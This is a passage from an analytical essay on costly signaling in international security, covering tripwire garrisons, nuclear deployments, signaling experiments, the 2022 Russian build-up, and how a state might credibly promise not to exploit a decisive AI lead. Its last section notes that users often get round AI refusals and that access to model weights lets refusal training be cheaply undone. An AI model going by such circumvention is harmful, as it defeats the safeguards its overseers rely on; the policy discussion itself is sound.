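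### Whether the deaths of soldiers force a response

Reiter and Poast argue that Schelling overestimated how much harder the deaths of troops stationed abroad would make it for a leader to stay out of a war. American forces eventually left Lebanon after the 1983 attack in Beirut and Somalia after the 1993 battle in Mogadishu, without a public backlash. After attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people in the fall of 1941, President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. Leaders also influence how the public responds, so a president who wants to avoid a war can play down an attack that another president would use to justify one.

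Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested public reactions in two survey experiments, described in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021, published 2023). Americans who read about a hypothetical attack on troops stationed overseas were only modestly more willing to escalate. Their answers suggested that they cared more about revenge than about protecting the country's reputation.

Hot Air's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018) reproduces survey results that show how small such effects can be. Support for defending a country under attack was about 3 percentage points higher when respondents read that tens of thousands of American troops were there than when they read that none were. A few thousand troops had the same effect, as Schelling's argument would suggest, but a 3-point difference would seldom decide whether a country goes to war. An alliance treaty with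 the attacked country raised support by about 5 points.

Survey respondents have not seen photographs of the dead or heard a president ask for war, so their answers may understate how the public would react to a real attack. An attacker also has to guess that reaction in advance, and even a risk that the surveys suggest is small might deter it. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, defends small garrisons on similar grounds. It argues that nationalism, which it regards as universal, binds the protector to respond, and that other scholars have underrated tripwires because setting them up costs so little.

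### When an attacker expects to win quickly

Even if a garrison's deaths would make a protector want to fight, an attacker may expect to win before help arrives. Scholars call such a rapid seizure a *fait accompli*. In the earlier example, the deaths raised the protector's loss from staying out to 55, above its loss of 50 from fighting. If the attacker can conquer the ally in a few days and fortify its coast, the loss from fighting might rise to 70, and the protector would again stay out. Reiter and Poast therefore think a deployment deters only if it is large enough to defeat an attack or slow it down.

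They also question whether West Berlin shows that tripwires work. Archives opened since Schelling wrote indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev planned to invade the city. In 1961 the Warsaw Pact debated how the West would react if East Germany closed its border, not whether to attack the garrison. The soldiers may have discouraged Soviet leaders from ever considering an invasion, but the archives contain no example of a planned attack that the garrison prevented.

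Korea is a better test because the number of American troops there changed quickly. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, and Kim said up to 20,000, compared with 60,000 in the South Korean army. Stalin refused, citing the American forces as one of his main reasons. By September North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 American troops remained. In April 1950, after Kim promised to win within days, Stalin approved the invasion and told him that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses."

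These exchanges are good evidence that Stalin cared about the local balance of forces, but weaker evidence about tripwires, because much else changed between the two decisions, including the first Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in the Chinese civil war. Stalin could also have taken the withdrawal as a sign that Washington cared less about South Korea. Reiter and Poast reply that he was still worried about American intervention in 1950, which is why he insisted on speed and secrecy. They do not claim that the withdrawal alone caused the war.

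The case also shows that a deployment guarantees little if the troops can leave. In about six months the United States removed most of a force that had helped to deter an attack. When the attack came, the United States sent an army back and fought for three years. Stalin had misjudged how it would respond, and the few hundred soldiers who remained had not corrected his mistake.

Reiter and Poast's other case, Belgium in 1914, is more speculative because Britain had no troops there. German generals mostly expected Britain to enter the war but thought its army would arrive too late to matter, so a token British force would have given them little new information. A large force at Liège could have upset their plan, which required taking the city's forts almost immediately. The Belgian chief of staff thought the city needed 60,000 defenders, but it had about 25,000 when the Germans attacked. It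 is plausible that a large British garrison would have deterred Germany, but Belgium's neutrality would have made it politically difficult to station one there in peacetime.

### Governments that prefer a way out

Reiter's 2025 book *Untied Hands* takes the argument further and argues that governments do not send small garrisons in order to commit themselves. Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy all stationed troops in Europe for other purposes, and none of them meant to leave the United States without a choice about whether to fight. Reiter also finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 gives its members room to stay out of a war, which helps explain why none has been clearly violated. When leaders want to look more determined, they prefer to sink costs, because money already spent does not stop them from changing course.

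Leaders may still bind themselves at times. Reiter describes one exception, President Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam. A rival may also believe that a garrison binds the government that sent it, even if it doesn't. But if Reiter is right about what governments prefer, the makers of a supposedly irrevocable commitment have probably kept a way out, and an observer should look for it.

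### Alliance treaties and nuclear weapons abroad

The strongest statistical evidence against preferring posture to declarations comes from *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser 2014). The paper examines whether a nuclear power can protect an ally by announcing a commitment to defend it, or must also station nuclear weapons there. Signaling theory gives some reason to expect the weapons to help, since a nuclear base combines several kinds of cost.

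Fuhrmann and Sechser used declassified documents and other historical sources to identify 23 foreign nuclear deployments between 1945 and 2000. They then compared attacks from 1950 to 2000 on states that did and did not host foreign nuclear weapons, and on states that did and did not have a formal defense pact with a nuclear power.

Fuhrmann and Sechser found that states with a nuclear-armed ally were significantly less likely to be attacked, and that alliances with nuclear powers deterred attacks much better than ordinary alliances. Hosting the ally's nuclear weapons made no statistically detectable difference. Many hosts were never attacked, but neither were many states without the weapons. In their summary, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), they conclude that words in this case "are as good as deeds."

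One possible reply is that nuclear powers put weapons where the danger was greatest. The allies that received them could then have been attacked as often as others even though the weapons were protecting them. But Sorg, who studied where the United States placed its nuclear weapons, found little sign that it chose sites to deter attacks on allies. The pattern better fits the aims of reassuring allies and projecting American power. Sorg's findings weaken the reply, although they cover only American deployments. They also suggest that many of the deployments were not designed to deter attacks on allies, which is the effect Fuhrmann and Sechser tested.

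Any effect is also hard to detect because there were only 23 deployments and attacks are rare. Suppose each deployment lasted fifteen years, making 345 years of hosting, and that a similar state without the weapons would suffer an attack once every fifty years. If the weapons had no effect, the hosts could expect about seven attacks. If the weapons halved the risk, they could expect three or four, and a statistical test might easily miss the difference. Failing to detect an effect therefore does not show that the weapons had none. The weapons could also prevent fewer attacks on hosts that already had a pact with a nuclear power, because the pact itself was preventing many.

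Some deployments may also have failed as signals of commitment because rivals did not know where the weapons were. Governments often kept the locations of their nuclear weapons secret, and researchers learned of some only when archives opened decades later. Soviet intelligence probably knew about many of the American sites, but a smaller country thinking of attacking its neighbor may not have.

### Whether a defense pact is just words

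The effect that Fuhrmann and Sechser attribute to defense pacts may partly come from the forces and preparations behind them. Rühle (2026), in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a believable promise to defend allies requires considerable military capabilities, and that the United States has kept a larger nuclear arsenal than it would need to protect only itself. Reiter thinks alliances deter mainly because they let members plan and train together in peacetime, which makes them stronger if war comes.

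If posture explains why pacts work, some part of it other than nuclear weapons on the ally's territory must be responsible. The size of the arsenal may not be the explanation either. Suh found no evidence that a superpower's nuclear advantage over the other superpower made disputes targeting its allies less likely during the Cold War. Joint planning and conventional forces are better candidates, but comparing hosts with non-hosts cannot show which of them matters.

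A treaty can also be harder to reverse than a deployment. The United States had to give a year's notice to end its defense treaty with Taiwan, a decision it announced publicly in December 1978. It had removed most of its troops from South Korea in 1949 in about half that time. But a government can weaken a treaty without leaving it. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes how the second Trump administration's defense strategy kept the promise of nuclear protection for Europe but expected the allies to provide most of the conventional deterrence. The article adds that the administration's attacks on the European Union and individual NATO members further reduced confidence in the American promise.

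Fuhrmann and Sechser's result is a serious objection to the claim that military hardware always persuades better than words, because it shows that a formal, public and prepared commitment can be more persuasive than an expensive deployment. But it doesn't show that a promise of peace can be as persuasive. A defense pact is a threat against anyone who might attack the ally, and good will is harder to prove than resolve.

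### Heavy ground forces and mobile forces

Nuclear bombs can leave an allied country by air in a day, so they may be a poor test of deployments that are hard to reverse. In the RAND study *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020) compared forces that differ in how easily they can move. They expected ground forces to deter better than aircraft, and aircraft better than ships. A carrier can sail away overnight, but a tank division needs barracks and depots and takes a long time to pack up. Decisions about overseas bases are generally difficult to reverse.

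The RAND team built yearly records of where the United States had stationed eight kinds of forces since the Second World War, including heavy and light ground units, fighters, bombers and aircraft carriers. They compared these with records of disputes between states, ranging from threats and troop movements to full-scale wars. They analyzed forces inside a possible target country separately from forces nearby. Because the United States tends to send troops where trouble is likely, they also estimated how likely each country was to receive troops and adjusted for it.

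Heavy ground forces and air defense units in the region were each associated with fewer conflicts. Frederick and colleagues found little, if any, evidence that air and naval forces had a deterrent effect. They suggest that mobile forces may represent a weaker commitment, but also that their effects may be harder to measure, since a ship can be in three countries' waters in a month. The U.S. Army sponsored the research, so independent confirmation would be useful. The results for heavy forces did, however, hold across many versions of the analysis.

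The RAND study's findings about location fit the theory of commitment less well. The study found the clearest benefits from heavy forces in nearby countries, but if troops deter by making it difficult for their government to stay out of a conflict, they should work best inside the threatened country. Light ground forces inside the threatened country were associated with more disputes, though not with more wars. This finding depends heavily on Japan, and the disputes may have come from rivals testing American resolve or from forces operating close together.

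Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Being There*. They found that allies were safer when a larger share of American capabilities was on their territory, and that deterrence failed more often when a larger share was nearby but outside the country. They argue that a nearby force can either intervene or stay out, so an attacker cannot be sure what it will do. The two studies measure forces and conflicts differently, so both could be partly right. But while the evidence is divided, it is hard to say how much heavy forces deter by committing the United States and how much by making an attack less likely to succeed.

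Forces sent during a crisis may have a different effect. In the RAND study, about two-thirds of all crises since 1946 escalated to major clashes or wars, but only a little over a quarter did when the United States sent forces. None escalated after it sent ground troops, and only one did after it sent aircraft. However, the United States sent forces in only about two dozen of the crises studied, and it could usually send ground troops only where it already had bases and supplies. The deployments seem to have helped keep the peace, but the countries they supported did no better at getting what they wanted.

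A 2020 opinion article in Breaking Defense argues that permanent deployments do little to deter aggression, but that moving carriers, amphibious forces or large numbers of troops and aircraft into a crisis does deter it. The article draws on a study by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. Its argument supports RAND's finding about crises but contradicts RAND's finding about permanent bases. One explanation consistent with both is that sending forces during a crisis shows what a government wants now, whereas a base shows what an earlier government wanted when the base was built.

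Permanent forces can also provoke. A later RAND report concluded that, depending on its type, American posture abroad can either deter or encourage hostile acts short of war, such as economic pressure, political subversion and military intimidation. A heavy ground force can alarm a rival for the same reasons that it convinces an ally. When Saddam Hussein moved troops toward Kuwait in 1994, his government took the arrival of American ground forces especially seriously because it thought air strikes could hurt the regime but an army could remove it.

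## How rivals read posture in practice

Signaling theory assumes an attentive and well-informed rival. To learn anything from a military move, the rival has to notice it, know roughly what it cost, and recognize that a state with other aims would not have made it. The rival must then act on that conclusion. American officials noticed Khrushchev's troop cuts but could not tell how much he was giving up. Experiments suggest that people often fail to act on a signal even when they know exactly what it cost.

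### Receivers who ignored costly threats

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, paid people to play a simple game in which a sender and a receiver both wanted a prize. The computer made half the senders resolved, meaning they would certainly fight if confronted, and half unresolved, meaning they would certainly back down. Every sender threatened to fight, but could either make the threat for free or pay 2 points for it. The receiver saw this choice, but not the sender's type, and then stayed out or confronted the sender. Before subtracting the price of the threat, the players earned these points:

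| | Receiver stays out | Receiver confronts |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved sender | 10 | 4 |
| Unresolved sender | 3 | 2 |
| Receiver facing a resolved sender | 6 | 2 |
| Receiver facing an unresolved sender | 6 | 10 |

An unresolved sender should never make a costly threat, because it would end up with at most 1 point, while a free threat would leave it with at least 2. A receiver who sees a costly threat should therefore conclude that the sender is resolved and stay out, earning 6 points rather than 2. If all resolved senders make costly threats, a free threat must be a bluff, and the receiver should confront it, earning 10 points rather than 6. Resolved senders who expect this will make the costly threat, because they end up with 8 points instead of 4.

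Quek ran the game online, where 112 senders and 110 receivers each played once, and in a laboratory, where 64 MIT students played three rounds. The online results exclude people who missed more than one test question about the rules.

| | Online | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved senders who paid | 30% | 49% |
| Unresolved senders who paid | 11% | 10% |
| Receivers who stayed out after a costly threat | 55% | 71% |
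| Receivers who stayed out after a free threat | 51% | 56% |

Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, though many resolved ones saved their points. Contrary to the theory, receivers' responses to costly and free threats did not differ significantly in either version (p = 0.74 and p = 0.16), and in the first laboratory round exactly half of them stayed out after each kind of threat.

The online receivers' mistake cost them money. They were responding to choices made by 30 earlier players. Nine of the 15 resolved senders in that group had paid, compared with three of the 15 unresolved ones, so a costly threat came from a resolved sender three times out of four. Confronting a costly threat was worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 points on average, while staying out was worth 6. Confronting a free threat was worth about 7.3 on average.

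Against receivers who behaved like the online group, resolved senders also did worse by paying, with an expected score of about 5.3 points compared with 7.1 for making the threat for free. A government with that experience would have good reason to stop sending costly signals, and its rivals would then have fewer to learn from.

The samples were small, so if costly threats had made receivers 20 percentage points more likely to stay out, each version of the game would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. Some effect may therefore exist, but it must be far smaller than the theory predicts, since the theory has every receiver yielding to a costly threat and none to a free one.

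Practice might help people read these signals. Quek's players had almost no chance to learn, because the online group played once and the students did not see any results until the end. In Yoder and Haynes's reassurance experiment, players did trust a partner's riskier gestures more. They played 24 to 43 games in a session and saw how each one turned out. Ross Miller and Charles Plott (1985) found a similar role for experience in laboratory markets where sellers could pay to signal the quality of their goods. In some of the markets, sellers of good and bad products came to send different signals, but often only toward the end. Governments are in a worse position than any of these players, since a foreign minister may see only one or two comparable crises in a career.

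People's stated views of a signal can also differ from how they respond to it. In Quek's later survey experiments, Americans rated threats with a high sunk cost as more credible than those with a low one, but rating a threat is easier than giving up a prize because of it.

The MIT students responded much more strongly to a different kind of move. In another game, one player was going to become stronger and could not promise to refrain from exploiting this, so the other had a reason to fight at once. The rising player could give up the future advantage, and half of those with this option did. War followed in 20 percent of those cases, compared with 77 percent of the cases in which they kept the advantage. The players chose for themselves whether to give it up, so those who did may have differed in other ways. But in a separate group that never had the option, 75 percent of games ended in war,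 which suggests that giving up the advantage made the difference. The weaker player only needed to see that the opponent could no longer take more later, and didn't have to judge the opponent's character. Fuerst recommends this kind of reassurance to rising states.

### What readers bring to a signal

Students and online workers might be bad at reading these signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, who are supposed to be good at it, and on the public. Tying hands and sinking costs each raised both groups' assessments of a state's resolve. These results support the theory more than those of the threat game do, although the politicians were only judging resolve and had nothing at stake in their answers.

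The politicians disagreed about how much weight to give a signal. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found that these differences followed the politicians' general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience.

Two ministers can read the same report of a troop withdrawal, both reason well, and still disagree about what it shows, because they may differ over how many aggressive governments would have done the same. This makes it hard for the withdrawing government to judge how large a sacrifice would be convincing, since it may not know the outlook of the minister it has to convince, and an election can replace that minister before the withdrawal is complete.

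Observers may also find threatening moves more credible than conciliatory ones. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, found that people treated the mobilization of even a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not treat the removal of even a large part as credible evidence of conciliation. The study attributes this to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good.

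Some of the asymmetry is reasonable, because aggressive states have more reason to look conciliatory than peaceful ones have to look aggressive. Ignoring a large withdrawal is harder to justify, especially if the withdrawal would weaken an attack. If governments react as the public did, a state that mobilizes a few brigades as a precaution could damage its reputation more than it can later repair by sending many more home.

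### What officials relied on in past crises

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) studied the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to push the Western powers out of the city. They digitized more than 18,000 declassified documents containing private statements, public statements and White House evaluations of Soviet resolve. They then used machine learning to classify the text and tested how much those evaluations responded to words and how much to material actions.

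Actions influenced the White House more than private or public statements did, which supports the view that posture is more persuasive than declarations. Private statements had more influence than public ones, which fits poorly with the theory of audience costs, since it implies that public threats should be more credible.

Katagiri and Min explain the result by the amount of information policymakers receive. Officials struggle to pick out real signals from constant noise, and public statements are noisier than private ones. The explanation is plausible for Khrushchev, who made many speeches, often with several audiences in mind. A private message from him to the president had one intended reader, and an action such as closing the border in Berlin in August 1961 was hard to overlook.

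Actions and words tend to come together, which weakens this evidence. If a government moves tanks and issues a warning in the same week, it may be hard to determine statistically which of them changed minds in Washington. The study also concerns resolve, since American officials wanted to know whether the Soviet Union would fight over Berlin. The evidence might rank differently in a study of how they read friendly Soviet gestures.

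Trager's 2017 book *Diplomacy* examines what British diplomats based their inferences on in the decades before the First World War. It gives private conversation more prominence than the Berlin study does, which fits Trager's account of how Russia learned in 1876 that Germany would probably support Austria. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because counting inferences doesn't measure how much each one mattered. An ambassador might talk to a foreign minister every week but see a mobilization only once in several years, so conversations could supply most of the diplomats' conclusions even if a single mobilization changed their minds more than a dozen conversations did. The two studies broadly agree on the value of private statements compared with public ones.

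Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) presents a more serious challenge because it questions whether a state reads signals as a single receiver. It uses about 30,000 archival documents to examine how Britain assessed Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how the Carter and Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union. In these cases, leaders and intelligence agencies paid attention to different evidence. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, especially their impressions of people they had met, and sometimes ignored costly signals. The agencies concentrated on the adversary's weapons and forces, which they had the staff and expertise to count.

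Neville Chamberlain notoriously trusted his own impressions of Hitler. After meeting him in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word." British intelligence had been following German rearmament for years. Four months later, in an exchange with Mussolini, Chamberlain himself asked why Germany wanted so many arms.

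Leaders within the same government also disagreed about a rival's intentions. When the Soviet Union airlifted weapons and Cuban troops to the Horn of Africa in 1977 and 1978, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw the airlift as evidence of expansionist aims, while the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought Moscow was taking advantage of a local conflict. A decade later, Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary until November 1987, did not share the president's growing trust in Gorbachev.

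These findings are hard to reconcile with the Berlin study, in which actions mattered most to the White House. The difference may arise partly because the officials were answering different questions. Whether Khrushchev would risk war over Berlin that month depended heavily on what Soviet forces were doing, whereas Yarhi-Milo's officials were judging an adversary's long-term aims, and any one troop movement is ambiguous evidence of those. Analysts also contribute to the evaluations that reach a president's office, so a measure based on thousands of documents could show a White House that responded to actions even if the president was responding to something else.

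If Yarhi-Milo is right, a state that changes its forces to reassure a rival will probably persuade the rival's analysts before it persuades their leader. After Gorbachev's troop cuts, for example, American analysts revised their views before Bush did. A summit and a withdrawal may therefore work best together, because the summit gives the leader a reason to reconsider and the withdrawal gives analysts something to confirm.

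### The Russian build-up around Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021 Russia began massing forces near Ukraine for the second time that year, while its officials denied any plan to invade. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told American negotiators in Geneva on 10 January 2022 that Russia had no intention of attacking. By 18 February the United States estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 at the end of January.

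Russia's posture contradicted its declarations, and Western governments gave more weight to the posture, but they disagreed about what it meant. The United States and Britain concluded that Russia was preparing for war. French and German officials thought for much longer that it was probably trying to frighten Ukraine and NATO into making concessions, and Ukraine's own leaders publicly played down the danger of a full invasion.

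Those who expected bargaining had reasonable evidence. In December 2021 Russia had published draft treaties in which NATO would promise to admit no new members and would withdraw forces from its eastern ones, so Moscow's terms for calm were public. Russia had also massed troops in the spring of 2021, then announced that they were going home after President Biden proposed a summit with President Putin. Finally, the force looked too small to conquer and hold a country of about 40 million people.

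General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, explained the French error to *Le Monde* shortly after the invasion. French intelligence had thought that Russia would suffer monstrous losses in conquering Ukraine and had other ways to get what it wanted. The analysts were right about the losses, but they were relying on their own estimate, and Putin appears to have expected the Ukrainian government to collapse quickly. A state that correctly estimates the losses an action would bring can still misread a rival that estimates them wrongly.

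Commercial satellites could photograph Russia's forces, but American and British intelligence also had secret information about Russia's plans. The two governments shared their conclusions widely but protected their sources, so their allies often had to decide whether to take those conclusions on trust. Many officials remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. In late January 2022, Reuters reported, citing American officials, that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the border, which suggested that it expected casualties. Ukraine's deputy defense minister denied the report.

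Russia's visible build-up was strong evidence that it was hostile but much weaker evidence of whether it would attack, so it could not settle that argument. A government that wants concessions has to make an invasion look likely, and the surest way to do that is to assemble the forces an invader would. In signaling theory, this is called pooling, because a state that plans to invade and one that plans to bargain send the same signal.

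Preparations that a government tries to hide are more revealing than those it displays. A bluffer gains nothing from a field hospital that nobody notices, but an invader still needs one. The blood supplies would therefore have been better evidence if the United States had discovered them despite Russian efforts to hide them than if Russia had left them for satellites to find. Jervis's indices have this advantage over deliberate signals, but it favors governments with good spies, and a government that discovers such evidence may be unable to show it to others without losing the source.

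On 15 February Russia's defense ministry announced that some units were returning to their bases. NATO replied that it saw no sign of a withdrawal, and American estimates of the force's size kept rising. Russia invaded on 24 February. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv that morning and had to leave by road.

The date of Putin's final decision remains uncertain. Both readings could have been partly correct in December if he wanted concessions and was prepared to fight if he didn't get them. Slantchev's argument about mobilization applies here too, since the army Russia assembled to support its demands also made war more attractive if those demands failed.

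### Whether one state can ever be sure of another

Cases like this seem to support Rosato, who argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015) that great powers cannot reach confident conclusions about one another's aims. Only a few people know what a government intends, and they have good reason to keep it secret and sometimes to lie about it. Foreign observers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as a country's ideology, its weapons, the treaties it has joined and its past conduct. Rosato thinks that states with very different intentions can look alike on all of these. Future intentions are even harder to judge, because leaders and their aims can change.

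Offensive realists conclude from this uncertainty, as Yoder and Haynes summarize their position, that a state must behave as if it were certain that others are hostile. None of the evidence from experiments or archives contradicts Rosato's premise that governments cannot be certain of each other's intentions, but the conclusion is harder to accept. Governments make most decisions without certainty, and treating every rival as an enemy has its own dangers, such as an arms race with a country that would have been content with peace. Glaser, Kydd and others reply that a rational state has to weigh these dangers against the danger of being exploited, and cannot discard evidence just because it falls short of proof.

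A modest change in the estimated chance that a rival is aggressive can change a government's best policy. Suppose a military buildup would do the government 20 units of harm, counting both the expense and the hostility it would provoke, but would prevent 80 units of harm if the rival turned out to be aggressive. The buildup is worthwhile only if the chance of an aggressive rival is above 25 percent. If a withdrawal by the rival lowers the government's estimate from 35 percent to 20 percent, the government should hold off. It could guard against the remaining risk with smaller measures, such as watching the border more closely or keeping reserves it can call up.

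Yoder and Haynes accept this reply as a matter of logic. They call offensive realism "demonstrably incoherent" as a theory of rational states but think it might still describe how people behave. A signal can be *objectively* credible, in that peaceful states are more likely to send it, without being *subjectively* credible to the officials who receive it. Yoder and Haynes's own players were more suspicious than they should have been, Quek's receivers ignored useful information, and the American public in *Quick on the Draw* did not respond to large withdrawals. But members of the Knesset did respond to costly signals, as did the White House during the Berlin crisis. Both cases concerned resolve, so the evidence that observers respond too little is strongest for reassurance.

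Even a rational government may have to behave as Rosato expects if a mistake would be disastrous. If the loss in the example were 1,000 instead of 80, the buildup would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival was aggressive exceeded 2 percent. Lowering the estimate from 35 percent to 20 percent would then not change the government's decision. To change it, the rival would need to make a gesture that almost no aggressive state would copy, or one that reduced the damage the rival could do.

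## Why costly signals weaken when AI promises a decisive advantage

Mistakenly trusting a rival could be disastrous if it were about to gain a large enough lead in artificial intelligence. Several American companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Some analysts expect such AI to give the first country that has it a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that the country could impose its will on rivals at little risk. A government that expected a rival to gain this advantage might start a war to prevent it, even at some risk of nuclear escalation.

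In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use advanced AI to destroy their sovereignty, even if it easily could. They argue that the United States has a selfish reason to try, because a preventive war would probably be very expensive even for the winner. Private companies build the most advanced systems, but the paper focuses on the government, partly because rivals may not distinguish between the two. A study it cites found that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

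### The signaling game

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's models of threats to this problem. Their game has four steps:

1. A state is either peaceful or aggressive. It knows which, but its rival does not.
2. The state chooses how costly a signal to send.
3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war.
4. If there is no war, the state gains a decisive lead in AI and chooses whether to exploit it.

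Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war. An aggressive state would gain 50 from exploiting the lead, a peaceful one would gain nothing, and the rival would lose 100 in either case. If the state gains the lead and holds back, neither side gains or loses anything. The rival would therefore fight a state it knew to be aggressive, because losing 10 is better than losing 100.

The table shows what an aggressive state ends up with if it sends a signal of cost *m* and the rival leaves it alone.

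| Kind of cost | It exploits its lead | It holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk or installment | 50 − *m* | −*m* |
| Tied hands or reducible | 50 − *m* | 0 |

An aggressive state that has incurred a sunk cost *m* always exploits its lead, because holding back wouldn't recover *m*. Imitating a peaceful state therefore gives it 50 − *m*. If it sends no signal, the rival attacks and it loses 10, so it will imitate unless *m* is above 60. A peaceful state gains from signaling only by avoiding a war in which it would lose 10, so it will accept a sunk cost of at most 10. No sunk cost is both high enough to deter imitation and low enough for a peaceful state to accept. As in the earlier reassurance example, only an aggressive state would accept a cost between 10 and 60. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

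This result assumes that sending the signal means the same loss for both types. A real sacrifice might be a greater loss for an aggressive state, as disbanding an invasion force is. But to separate the types here, the aggressive state's loss would have to be more than six times the other type's (over 60, against 10 at most), compared with two and a half times in the earlier example. Few sacrifices available today would be enough, because a state with a decisive lead could probably do without whatever it had given up.

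### Reassurance that reveals nothing

A tied-hands penalty of at least 50 leaves an aggressive state with nothing to gain by exploiting its lead, so it holds back. Aggressive and non-aggressive states both agree to the penalty, because it applies only if they exploit their lead and agreeing to it averts a war. The rival therefore learns nothing about the state's aims, but it is safe whatever they are. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would not reveal any more, because an aggressive state would still rather agree to it and hold back than fight.

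Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive state may fear that a rival will catch up if the state doesn't use its lead. Suppose that after accepting a penalty of 70, the state would lose 15 by holding back, because of this fear, or 20 by exploiting its lead. It would rather refuse the penalty and lose 10 in a war. A peaceful state without this fear accepts the penalty. The penalty therefore distinguishes the two types, but only because the aggressive one prefers to fight.

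It is hard to say who would inflict a penalty of 50. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. Foreign governments usually punish broken promises in later dealings, which would matter little to a country that no longer needed their cooperation. Ruling as a hated tyrant would still have drawbacks compared with prospering peacefully, but they probably wouldn't be large enough to make the promise credible.

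A reducible cost would not depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States could deposit assets with a third party and lose them if it attacked. The deposit would again have to be worth at least 50. If the third party returned it on a fixed date, an aggressive government could attack the day after. But the United States would have little reason to hand over anything it needed if it would never get it back. A country strong enough to crush a rival might also be able to take its deposit back by force, although the third party could destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack.

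### Shifting power and changing aims

Governments would have to agree on a penalty or deposit before the lead existed, and Patell and Guest give two reasons why it might not work afterward. They call the first the *power shift problem*. A sum that is enormous today may be trivial to a country with powerful AI. A deposit worth a tenth of a country's annual output would be worth only a hundredth if AI made its economy ten times larger. One speculative remedy is to pledge things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. The shift in power also makes past conduct weaker evidence of intent, as it does for any rising state.

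The second is the *type shift problem*. A state's aims can change because new people take office, or because the prospect of great power changes the people already there. Suppose the rival is sure that the United States is peaceful now, but thinks there is a probability *p* that it will be aggressive when it gains the lead and will exploit that lead. The rival would then lose 100*p* on average by waiting and 10 by going to war. It will wait only if *p* is no higher than its loss from war divided by its loss from exploitation, which here is 10/100, or 10 percent.

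The risk from ordinary politics could exceed that limit. A 3 percent chance of such a change each year becomes a 14 percent chance over five years. A decisive lead might also last indefinitely, so the rival would have to worry about every later government too.

Patell and Guest present changing aims as a weakness of tied hands, but a penalty of 50 would also deter a newly aggressive government if exploiting the lead were worth no more than 50 to it. The danger is a government that values domination more than the negotiators expected. If exploiting the lead were worth 80 to it, that government would accept the penalty and attack.

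Laws could make it harder for a new president to act alone. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action, but existing proposals might not cover an attack that relied on AI. A 2014 war powers bill that never passed would have applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and would last more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Restrictions written specifically for such weapons could also alarm rivals, who might infer that the United States expected to have them soon.

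### Removing the option to attack

The United States could instead try to make exploiting its lead extremely difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. If the guarantee worked, neither new wealth nor a new president would restore that option. For instance, the United States might build AI that cannot design devastating new weapons, or that refuses to even when the government asks.

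Another approach is to restrict the weapons themselves. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *active shields*, weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. Such a weapon could fire only after confirming that its owner was under attack. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, are a partial precedent, but they only prevent unauthorized use, so the government that installed them can still fire the weapons.

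Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the arsenal and the rival could check that nobody had removed the limits or built other weapons without them. The sensors would have to be very hard to fool, since an owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and an enemy might disguise a real attack to keep them locked. Limits based on location are easier to make reliable because the weapon only has to detect its own position.

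Guarantees about AI systems would be harder still. Developers cannot yet make AI reliably refuse particular requests, and users often find ways around the refusals. Patell and Guest describe several further obstacles:

- *Verification*: A rival would have to confirm that the AI systems it knew about lacked the dangerous abilities or would refuse to use them. Even a reliable test could soon be out of date, because anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.
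- *Secret projects*: The rival would also have to rule out systems it did not know about, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.
- *Dual-use research*: An AI that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons. Preventing this could mean giving up much of its value to science.
- *Successor systems*: An AI that would never help with an attack might help to build a later one that would. Each generation would have to pass its limits on to the next.

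Limits that lasted through many generations would also be dangerous, because developers might be unable to correct a faulty system and somebody could use the same technique to make bad aims permanent.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

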